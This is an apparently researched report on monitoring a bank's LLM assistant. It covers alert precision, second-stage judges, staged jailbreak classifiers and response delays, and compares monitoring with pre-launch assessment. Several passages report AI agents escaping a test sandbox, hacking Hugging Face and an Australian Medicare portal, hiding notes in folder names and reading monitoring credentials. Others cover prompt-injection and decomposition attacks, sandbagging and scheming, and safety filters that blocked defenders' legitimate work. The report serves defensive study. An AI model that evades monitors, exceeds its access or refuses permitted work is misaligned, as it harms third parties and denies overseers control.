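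Switching to another judge may only exchange one kind of error for another. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 LLMs as judges on 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Asking the judges to quote evidence for their verdicts made them miss fewer safety violations but raise many more false alarms about them. This creates a trade-off for the bank, because quotations would also help reviewers check alerts quickly.

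### What is known about the reviewers

Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention and accuracy when most alerts are false. Axelsson expected it to ruin intrusion detection, but in 2000 he knew of no experiments on it in computer security. He relied instead on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. For the bank's reviewers, 99 per cent of alerts would be false.

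Later evidence comes mostly from security operations centres, where analysts review alarms about an organisation's computers. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of how these analysts see their alarms, so the 99 per cent in its title should not be taken as a measured rate. It associates poor alarms with "alarm burnout" and recommends tools whose alarms are easier to interpret. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of such centres, found that managers and analysts disagreed about some of their centres' problems. The bank's manager should therefore ask the reviewers how useful the alerts are.

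Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* reports a survey of hundreds of security professionals, who blamed false alarms for burnout and for letting real threats slip through. The survey came from Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection tools and benefits from dissatisfaction with competitors' products. All three sources record what people say about their work, and none measures how much accuracy falls as false alarms increase.

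For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked which indicated a true security problem. The employees were right 83 per cent of the time but could rarely justify their answers correctly. If the bank records only the verdict "harmless", a colleague is unlikely to notice that the reasoning was wrong.

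The base-rate problem also applies to human reviewers. If the bank's reviewers correctly judged 83 per cent of true alerts and the same share of false ones, they would recognise 15 of the day's 18 real failures and wrongly confirm about 340 harmless conversations. Only about 4 per cent of the failures they confirmed would be real. Bank staff might do better than this, since a leaked account number is easier to recognise than a network intrusion, but 12 people in one centre are too few to support a general estimate.

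*PreAct-Bench* (2026) has the closest measurement involving LLMs. People read the opening steps of an agent's task and judged whether it would end in an unethical act. They did well, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.907. But pairs of readers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.464 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. About half the examples were unethical, and the researchers excluded the weakest readers, so the task was much easier than reviewing a queue of 2,000 false alarms.

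None of these studies observed people reviewing alerts from an LLM monitor. The bank's reviewers would plausibly become less careful, but the size of the effect is unknown. The bank could measure it by mixing invented failures into the queue and comparing how many the reviewers recognise on a Monday morning and on a Friday afternoon.

### Fitting the alerts to the staff

The bank can set the threshold according to how many alerts its staff can read. Four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alerts can read 288 a day. If the scores of failures and harmless conversations both follow bell curves of the same width, a stricter threshold that cuts false alerts from 2,000 to about 270 a day also cuts true alerts from 18 to about 15. Precision rises to 5 per cent, but the bank misses about five failures a day instead of two.

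Even at 5 per cent precision, alerts are far better than random sampling at finding serious failures, because 285 conversations chosen at random each day would include a serious failure only about once every five weeks.

A fixed alert budget is risky because the number of alerts stays the same however well the monitor is working. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their detectors to an unfamiliar area of work, they used 200 unlabelled sessions to reset each threshold so that it produced the usual number of alerts. This more than halved the logistic regression's false-positive rate, to between 22 and 31 per cent, but the neural network's recall fell to between 12 and 27 per cent. The bank can control the number of alerts without labels, but it needs labels to check whether the alerts flag the right conversations.

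Ranking alerts by severity helps staff decide which to read first. A simple rule is to multiply the chance that an alert is real by the loss if it is. An alert with a 1 per cent chance of being a leaked account number, where a leak costs £20,000, has an expected loss of £200. An alert with a 30 per cent chance of being a rude reply that costs £50 in goodwill has an expected loss of £15. Staff should read the first alert sooner, even though it is much more likely to be false. Ranking by severity can therefore put more false alarms at the top of the queue, and the bank should warn reviewers to expect this.

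Grouping related alerts saves more time. If 300 of the false alerts are about inheritance, one person can read a sample and close the rest together. This works well when the alerts share a cause, such as an assistant that keeps inventing the same refund, but badly for isolated failures. If a group of 50 alerts contains one real failure and the reviewer reads a sample of five, there is a 90 per cent chance that the reviewer will dismiss the failure with the rest.

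The bank can also group alerts by customer and wait for a second one before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. If customers each have five conversations in a week and the false-positive rate is 1 per cent, about 4.9 per cent of honest customers will trigger at least one false alert, but only 0.1 per cent will trigger two or more, assuming the alerts are independent. A fraudster who makes five attempts, each with a 90 per cent chance of detection, will almost certainly trigger at least two.

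The alerts are probably not independent, because a customer who writes in an unusual style will keep doing so and may trigger an alert every time. The rule also misses failures that happen only once. For example, someone who has just received a stranger's account details may never contact the assistant again.

### Auditing conversations without alerts

A conversation that the monitor does not flag has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of containing a serious failure. This is weak evidence that the monitor works well, because the chance was only 1 in 10,000 before monitoring. Axelsson noted the same effect in intrusion detection, where the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct because intrusions are rare.

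Random audits are a slow way to find failures the monitor misses. The monitor misses two failures a day among about 198,000 unflagged conversations. If staff read 200 of these at random every day, they will find a missed failure about once every 16 months. If they find none in a month, after reading 6,000 conversations, then by the rule of three the monitor could still be missing up to about 99 failures a day, and its recall could be as low as 15 per cent.

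The bank can find missed failures faster by sampling mostly conversations that score just below the threshold. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 4,000 conversations with the next-highest scores contain slightly more than one of the two missed failures. If the bank read 200 of them a day, it would find a missed failure about every 17 days. Some of the sample should still come from all unflagged traffic, because a failure in ordinary language may score far below the threshold.

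### Adding a second judge

The bank can have a stronger LLM reread all 2,018 alerts before any go to staff. Suppose this judge, like the monitor, recognises 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. If its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, it confirms about 16 of the 18 true alerts and 20 of the 2,000 false ones. Staff then spend three hours reading 36 alerts, 45 per cent of which are real, but the bank misses about two more failures a day.

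The calculation depends on the judge being wrong about only 1 per cent of the conversations it receives. But it receives the 2,000 harmless conversations that looked most suspicious to the monitor, and many may look suspicious to the judge as well. If both have the same false-positive rate f, and the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, the judge repeats this share of the monitor's false alarms:

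f + ρ(1 − f).

When ρ is 0, the share is f. Since f is small, even a weak correlation has a large effect. The table assumes that the judge still confirms 90 per cent of the true alerts.

| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms the judge repeats | False alerts for staff | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20 | 45% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 119 | 12% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 218 | 7% | 20 |
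| 0.3 | 31% | 614 | 3% | 53 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the false alerts by 11 here. Correlated misses do less harm in this arrangement, because failures that the monitor overlooks never reach the judge, whether or not the judge would have caught them.

Two LLMs given the same instructions may be far from independent. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the Llama and Claude versions of AlignmentCheck agreed about which sessions to flag with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This kappa also counts sessions that both versions judged correctly, so it does not measure the correlation between their false alarms. The bank can estimate that directly by having staff identify a few hundred of the monitor's false alerts and counting how many the judge also flags.

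The first stage should also be limited to dismissing a conversation or passing it to the LLM judge, so that the judge has a chance to correct every false alarm. Felicia and colleagues instead let their pattern search settle a case in either direction when it was confident, and sent only uncertain cases to the judge. This combination flagged 44.4 per cent of clean sessions, compared with 5.6 per cent for the judge alone, and caught fewer rogue ones. Most of its false alarms presumably came from cases that the pattern search settled without the judge.

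### Staged classifiers in production

Anthropic has published figures for a staged system on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The paper focuses on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which monitors the model's activations and uses very little compute, checks every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, a small LLM also scores the exchange, and the system decides based on a weighted average of the two scores.

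The company ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which tests a system on live traffic without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05 per cent for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 per cent of what it received. At the bank's volume, the second stage would check 11,000 conversations a day, and the system would raise 100 final alerts.

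The paper doesn't report how many of the marked exchanges were really harmful, so the classifier's precision is unknown. Even if none were, the false-positive rate would be only 0.05 per cent, which is remarkably low for live traffic. A bank monitor with that false-positive rate and 90 per cent recall would produce 18 true and 100 false alerts a day, a precision of 15 per cent. Staff could review all 118 alerts in under ten hours. But a bank monitor would look for invented refunds and leaked addresses rather than weapons instructions, and a classifier might not separate these from ordinary banking as accurately.

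The two stages mainly saved computing and do not explain the low refusal rate. An earlier system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested on 5,000 conversations, had increased refusals by 0.38 per cent. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared several designs, a single LLM classifier that read every exchange refused 0.038 per cent of production traffic, slightly less than the final two-stage system. The final system used about one-fortieth as much computing as that single classifier.

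Using a probe for the first stage helped with correlated errors. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with an LLM classifier's scores than two LLM classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an LLM classifier also worked better than combining the two LLM classifiers. Because these were all attacks, the comparison is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

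A bank that rents its model can't build such a probe, but it can give its second stage evidence that the monitor lacks. A short program can check whether an account number in a reply belongs to the customer who is logged in. Both the monitor and an LLM judge may flag the daughter's question about her late father's account, but this program would flag the exchange only if the reply contained an account number that wasn't hers. To identify invented refunds, the judge needs the bank's refund policy as well as the conversation.

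## Delays and blind spots in monitoring

A program that checks the account numbers in a reply takes a fraction of a second, so the bank can run it before the reply goes out and prevent a leak. If the bank instead runs it overnight on the day's logs, the program finds the leak after a stranger has read the reply. Its true-positive rate is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how much harm the program prevents.

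### From event to remedy

Before a continuing failure stops, the system must record it, the monitor must score it, and people must review the alert, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The total delay is

T = t(record) + t(score) + t(review) + t(decide) + t(act).

If failures continue at a rate of r an hour and the remedy takes effect after T hours, r × T failures occur before it does. For example, an update might make the bank's assistant invent a refund in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, or 200 times a day.

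| Stage | What happens at the bank | Hours | Invented refunds meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The log server receives the conversation | 1 | 8 |
| Scoring | The monitor runs overnight | 11 | 92 |
| Review | A member of staff reaches the alert | 8 | 67 |
| Decision | Managers discuss it at the next day's meeting | 24 | 200 |
| Action | Engineers restore the old version | 4 | 33 |
| Total | | 48 | 400 |

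Scoring every conversation immediately would prevent about 92 of the 400. Letting the reviewer switch off answers about refunds without waiting for the meeting would prevent about 200 and require no new software.

Poor records make the later stages take longer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent retrieves a web page that contains a hidden instruction to call a payment tool. If the log includes a hash of each retrieved document's text, a reviewer can check whether somebody has altered the page.

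### Holding replies or reading logs

A blocking monitor holds each reply while scoring it, whereas a log monitor scores replies after customers have received them. If a blocking check takes one second per reply, a customer waits five extra seconds over a five-reply conversation, which most would tolerate. A judge that takes ten seconds per reply would add 50 seconds.

Wrongly blocked requests are usually the bigger problem. If the bank's monitor blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 18 failures a day but interrupt about 2,000 harmless conversations, or 111 for each failure. Each wrongful block would leave a customer without an answer, whereas a false alert that is only logged takes five minutes of staff time.

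Let p be the monitor's precision, L the loss from a failure and C the cost of a wrongful block. Blocking is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C.

If a wrongly blocked customer phones an adviser and the call costs £5, the bank should block only failures that cost more than about £555, such as a £20,000 leak but not a rude reply that costs £50 in goodwill. If the monitor flagged only 0.05 per cent of harmless conversations, the threshold would fall to about £28 and the bank could block rude replies too.

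Safety filters can also slow the response to an emergency by wrongly blocking defenders, who can look much like attackers when they paste in an attacker's code. After an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events. According to The Record, the team complained that the models' safety filters blocked the analysis.

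A compromise is to hold only the actions that could do serious damage. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Those runs came from an attack, so they are a poor guide to how often auto-review would interrupt honest work. The bank could hold card freezes and changes of address for review, and read ordinary replies after they are sent. Replies about invented refunds would still reach customers, because they involve no tool call.

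### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor can also correctly detect danger in a long conversation but misidentify when the danger begins. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured this with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests (a decomposition attack). In others, the agent obeys a harmful instruction it reads in something like an email (a prompt injection attack).

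Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes with the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first flag falls between those messages, so a first flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

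The transcripts are synthetic. The researchers took the harmful requests and the opening steps of the injection attacks from published test collections, and Google's Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's messages and made up the results of its tool calls. For the decomposition attacks, Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm began. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message 67.5 per cent of the time, so the edges of the windows are somewhat uncertain.

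The table shows results for four monitors that used Gemma 4 as the judge. The figures are percentages of harmful transcripts, with thresholds that flagged at most 10 per cent of harmless ones.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: flagged | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: flagged | Injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, from the current message alone | 78 | 33 | 82 | 62 |
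| The intent of all the tasks together, from the whole conversation | 96 | 17 | – | – |
| The agent's current action, from the whole conversation | 94 | 43 | 99.7 | 95 |
| Quotations that another model picks from the conversation | 93 | 50 | 99.5 | 90 |

A dash means that no threshold met the 10 per cent limit. On injection attacks, the monitor that judged intent flagged at least 63 per cent of harmless transcripts at every threshold the researchers could set.

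On decomposition attacks, monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag inside the window on only 33 to 50 per cent of harmful transcripts. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold using the same transcripts they scored. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

These monitors still flagged most of the attacks, and almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps, though in one case nothing harmful had happened. Accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised the share counted as on time by 14 to 27 points.

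Blocking a conversation at an early flag may stop an attack, but it will also stop honest users who take the same first steps. If the flag goes to a reviewer instead, they may see only ordinary requests and close the alert. At the bank, a fraudster might ask how to change a phone number, then how to add a payee, then how to raise a transfer limit, but thousands of customers ask the first question for good reasons.

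The monitors also raised false alarms. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful decomposition transcripts in which the agent refused instead. With most of the models tested as judges, action-based monitors flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the copies even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. One monitor gave the refusal messages suspicion scores of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 with nearly every model. The researchers count these flags as false because the agent did nothing harmful. A bank might want to know that somebody had tried to open an account in a stranger's name, but it should queue such attempts separately from real failures.

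The benchmark contains no real customers, and the benchmark's paper cautions against treating high AUCs as proof that monitors are ready to block live traffic. At its 10 per cent limit on false positives, the bank would also get about 20,000 false alerts a day.

### Two incidents inside OpenAI

Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection and response can take. Both involved OpenAI's own agents during internal training and evaluation, so OpenAI may notice customers misusing its systems faster or more slowly.

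In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find the answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities. Its technical report gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network. Staff trace the activity to the test and let it continue |
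| 5 July | A second alert follows the crash of an internal software server. Staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and they rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
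| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins to contain them |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its agents as the likely cause. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion four days earlier. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The first alert came two weeks before the attack. Staff discovered then that agents were using the software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After the second alert, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how important those messages were. The monitor had worked on 27 June, but the decision that followed caused the delay. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

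Outside reviewers have not determined whether that decision was reasonable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The attack also moved too fast for a daily review of logs. Agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They could also threaten the monitoring itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

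OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also claims that its current monitors, which read the reasoning that models write as they work, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this claim after studying the attack, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test on a previously unseen attack. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test.

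The other incident took much longer to discover. An experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines when it broke into an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that this happened during internal training and evaluation. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the August date, citing government documents.

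OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The company emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

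The government's own systems also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by late September it had acknowledged that the model did access some, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

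The harm seems to have been limited. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". If the portal had held medical histories, the same delay could have left patients unaware for almost three months that somebody had copied theirs.

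Anthropic's November 2025 account of an espionage campaign concerns customer traffic. The company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. A small number of the intrusions had succeeded, so monitoring ended the campaign but didn't prevent all the harm. The ten days start at detection, whereas OpenAI's 9 and 54 days run from the event to its discovery, so the figures don't show that Anthropic detects attacks sooner.

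### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

Faster review doesn't help if the monitor never receives the traffic. The clearest case is an open-weight model that somebody runs on their own computer. A fraudster can use a private copy to write messages in the bank's name, and neither the developer nor the bank will see the conversation. Rao and colleagues report that a participant at the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

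Monitoring also can't review traffic that has been deleted. If OpenAI had kept its records for only 30 days, it could not have found the Medicare break-in by looking back after 54 days. The bank faces the same problem if it deletes transcripts every month and a customer complains in the third month about a promised refund.

Rao and colleagues report that employees with access to an approved AI tool may still send some queries to other services through their personal accounts. A bank employee might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her own phone because it writes better letters. The bank's monitor would not record the disclosure, and stricter filters on the approved tool might lead more staff to do the same.

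Even when all the traffic is recorded, each organisation may hold too little of it to recognise the harm. A bank knows whether a customer is entitled to a refund, but the company that supplies its model does not. The supplier may notice the same suspicious prompt at 40 banks, while each bank sees it once. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing their logs.

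The Hugging Face attack was spread out in this way. Agents in separate tests passed notes to one another in folder names, and some retrieved stolen data by having an outside service take a screenshot of a web page. A reviewer who read one agent's log would have found only a fragment of the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the connection by matching credentials found in the files of OpenAI's agents to ones that Hugging Face had replaced after the theft.

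### The privacy cost

The bank could reduce these blind spots by keeping more conversations for longer and letting more people read them, but both steps would further reduce its customers' privacy. With 2,000 false alerts a day, reviewers would read about 730,000 harmless conversations a year, including some about debts, divorces and deaths. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false positives as both an ethical and a practical problem.

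Removing names only partly protects users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of activity can identify a user even when an identifier alone would not. For example, a conversation about an inheritance, a house sale and a move to a particular village may be enough to identify someone.

Masking can also hide the failure. If the bank masks every account number before review, the reviewer cannot tell whether the assistant gave a customer somebody else's. The bank can avoid this by running its account-number check before masking the text and giving the reviewer only the result. That works for failures a simple program can recognise. But somebody has to read most of the conversation to judge whether the assistant pressed a grieving customer to take a loan.

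Summaries like those from Anthropic's Clio reveal little about any one customer, but they also leave out rare failures. Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The bank could use summaries to follow general trends, open full transcripts only for serious alerts, and record who opened each one. Its investigations would then take longer, as Anthropic's did under Anthropic's own privacy controls.

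### Who may act

An alert is useful only if somebody has the authority to respond to it. At the NIST workshops in April and May 2025, participants asked who was responsible for resolving incidents and, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another participant did not know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary security weakness. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions and also record a complaint that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

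The two OpenAI incidents raised the same questions more than a year later, when an on-call team let a test continue and a notice about a government break-in went to an inbox for public tips. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart.

In the bank's case, only the provider can repair the rented model, and only the bank can disconnect the card-freezing tool or warn a customer whose details have leaked. If a reviewer finds a leak at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, she needs to know whether she may switch the assistant off herself. An hour's shutdown would affect about 8,300 conversations on average, so she may hesitate unless the bank has told her in advance that it will accept the disruption from a false alarm.

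## Using monitoring and assessment together

Repeating the pre-launch assessment takes the bank's risk team several weeks, and monitoring takes reviewers' time every day. The manager's finance director asks her whether the bank needs both. He suggests that the risk team could skip its next assessment if the monitor already scores every conversation.

### The arguments for and against replacement

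The argument for replacing further assessments with monitoring is that an assessment describes the assistant on one day, and the assistant then changes. Customers' conversations are also better evidence of how it behaves than conversations that testers invent, and a monitor collects this evidence every day. On this view, a second assessment would give the bank older and less realistic information at extra cost.

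Companies that sell security software often argue along these lines, and they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Kovrr's *Real-Time AI Security Monitoring* (2026) says that a security test of a web application stays broadly valid until somebody changes the application, whereas an assessment of an AI system "starts expiring immediately". The article's reasons are that the same prompt can produce different answers, the provider can revise the model, and the documents the system retrieves keep changing. It ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Kovrr's product. Kovrr still does not recommend dropping assessments. It accepts that formal documentation, several days of adversarial testing, and attacks that need human creativity all require a bounded exercise, and that monitoring informs these exercises but does not replace them.

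The argument against replacing one-time assessment with monitoring is that monitoring starts only once customers face the risk, depends on an earlier judgement about which failures matter, and cannot reveal an ability that nobody has used. The claims on both sides are partly right.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Random variation in a model's answers is a poor reason to call an assessment out of date. If the assistant fails in 1 conversation in 10,000 in March and nothing changes, it will fail at the same rate in April. A single test run is weak evidence even on the day of the test because the answers vary, and the remedy is to run the test more times.

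Revised models and new documents do make results out of date, but not always immediately. The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues found about one suspected change per endpoint every 14 months. If changes arrive at random at that average rate, the chance that a rented model changes within a year of its assessment is

1 − e^(−12/14) ≈ 58 per cent.

Within a month it is about 7 per cent. The bank's own figure could be higher, because the method probably misses small changes, or lower, because most of the changes affected open-weight models. The bank's documents change much more often, since staff may upload a new fee list in any week.

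An external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a stricter argument about versions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In this one, published in 2025, DeepMind argued that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model would need to be very good at hiding its actions and aware of its own situation, and DeepMind cited Gemini's poor results on test tasks as evidence that it lacked the necessary abilities.

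*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes about four person-months spent looking for weaknesses in that safety case. One of the reviewers' objections is that developers keep updating a model between major releases. The reviewers argue that safety evidence for version X gives no guarantee for version X + δ, where δ is a further change, unless the developer controls such changes and repeats its tests after each one. They cite the security company CrowdStrike, which had validated its base product but crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 by sending out a faulty configuration update.

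This objection holds even if the original tests were excellent. However, the reviewers argue from engineering practice and did not test successive versions of Gemini. They have good grounds for saying that old results offer no guarantee, but those results can still be useful. If the bank adds one line about tone to the system prompt, last month's tests are still useful evidence about leaked account numbers. The tests are much less useful after a silent update, because the bank does not know how large δ is.

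Barrett and colleagues propose change control and repeated testing to deal with assessments going out of date, so this problem is at least as much a reason to assess more often as it is to monitor. Monitors and their baselines can also go out of date after an update.

Some parts of an assessment also go out of date faster than others. When the model version changes, the earlier test results may no longer hold, but a leaked account number is as serious as before. So the bank can keep most of its threat analysis and repeat only the tests that the change could affect.

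### Evidence from real use

Real traffic is the best evidence of how often familiar failures occur, which is why OpenAI's deployment simulation replays real conversations. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Barrett and colleagues note that when a system could do severe harm, safety engineers typically demand a failure probability of around one in a billion. They argue that no known method can demonstrate a probability that low through black-box testing alone, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs.

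Traffic is also black-box evidence. To show that some disaster happens in fewer than one conversation in a billion, the bank would need 3 billion conversations without one, by the rule of three. At 200,000 conversations a day, that would take 41 years, and the bank would have to keep the same model and make no grading mistakes throughout.

For failures this severe, the bank needs other kinds of evidence. Besides testing and experience from use, the reviewers list formal analysis, the reasoning behind a design, checks on the organisation's processes and independent assessment. For example, an engineer can read the short program that checks account numbers in replies and confirm that its logic is sound, which would be better evidence than another year without a known leak.

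Monitoring traffic also cannot reveal an ability that nobody has used. An assessment can test for one, but its tests may be too narrow. DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, and Barrett and colleagues concluded that nine of them checked essentially the same thing: whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They also object that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Because they set out to find flaws in the case, as they recommend reviewers do, a more sympathetic reader might grade some of the evidence higher, though the overlap between the nine tests is harder to dispute.

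### Current data and earlier judgements

A monitor's data are current, but its alerts depend on a baseline and a threshold that someone chose earlier. People also take time to respond to the alerts. Barrett and colleagues cite the trading company Knight Capital, which released faulty software in August 2012. The software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. A daily review of the logs would have found the fault too late to prevent the loss.

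The bank can open a new version to 5 per cent of customers first, or hold risky tool calls for a check, to reduce the harm done before a failure is detected. But those customers still face the risk, and a check can stop only the problems it detects. The objection that monitoring begins after exposure is therefore strong for severe failures and much weaker for minor ones.

Less obviously, monitoring needs an assessment to establish what matters. An anomaly detector runs without a list of harms, and grouping conversations by subject can uncover problems that nobody expected. But someone still has to decide that an invented refund is serious and a poem about pirates is not. That decision requires a threat analysis, which is only one part of an assessment and may need no test prompts.

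Monitoring can improve that analysis in return. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrated on categories defined in advance. An assessment of the bank's assistant could easily have the same weakness. If conversation groups show that customers have started asking the assistant to explain letters from debt collectors, the risk team can add that use to its next set of tests.

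Some of the disagreement is about what "continuous" means. Kovrr points out that sellers use the word for several activities, including inspecting messages as they pass, comparing behaviour with a baseline, and repeating a set of attacks on a schedule. The last is a frequent assessment. A bank that buys a "monitoring" product to replace its assessments may therefore find that the product's most useful feature is a monthly assessment, or that the product doesn't include one.

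### Where monitoring can carry most of the weight

A rough calculation shows when an assessment before launch is worth its cost. For one type of fault, its value is about

q × r × T × L.

Here q is the chance that the assessment finds and prevents a fault that would otherwise reach customers. The fault would cause r failures a day for T days before monitoring led somebody to stop it, and each failure would cost L.

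Suppose a separate tool gives out branch opening hours, and a fault makes it give the wrong hours 50 times a day. Monitoring takes two days to stop the fault, each mistake costs £10, and an assessment would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing the fault. The assessment is worth £500, so the bank should not pay £40,000 for it. Now suppose a fault in the main assistant leaks account details 20 times a day, and each leak costs £20,000. With the same delay and the same chance of prevention, the assessment is worth £400,000. It would cover its £40,000 cost even if the chance of prevention were only 1 in 20.

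The formula assumes that the monitor will eventually detect the fault. If it never does, T has no limit, so the bank should make monitoring its main safeguard only where failures are frequent and easy to recognise. The formula also treats every loss as a financial one that the bank can afford. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from the most advanced AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the chance to learn from accidents, as other industries did to become safer. The bank could also cause irreversible harm on a smaller scale, for example by revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner.

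Monitoring can provide most of the protection when each failure does little harm, the bank can correct it afterwards, and the system has no tools for taking action. The opening-hours tool meets these conditions, and so does an internal program that suggests titles for meeting notes. Somebody must first check that the conditions hold, because meeting notes may contain customers' medical details. That check is a small assessment that might take an hour instead of a month.

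### Giving each assumption an alarm

The risk team's approval of the main assistant depends on assumptions about who will use it, which model will answer, how often it will fail and what it can do. Monitoring can check whether these assumptions remain true. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers specify which changes would invalidate a safety case, how long it should last and how they will detect that it no longer holds. The bank can do the same by giving each assumption an indicator, a threshold, an owner and an action.

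| Assumption in the assessment | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User population: nearly all users are adults | Weekly share of conversations from account holders under 18 | 2% | Product manager | Test the assistant on teenagers' questions within two weeks |
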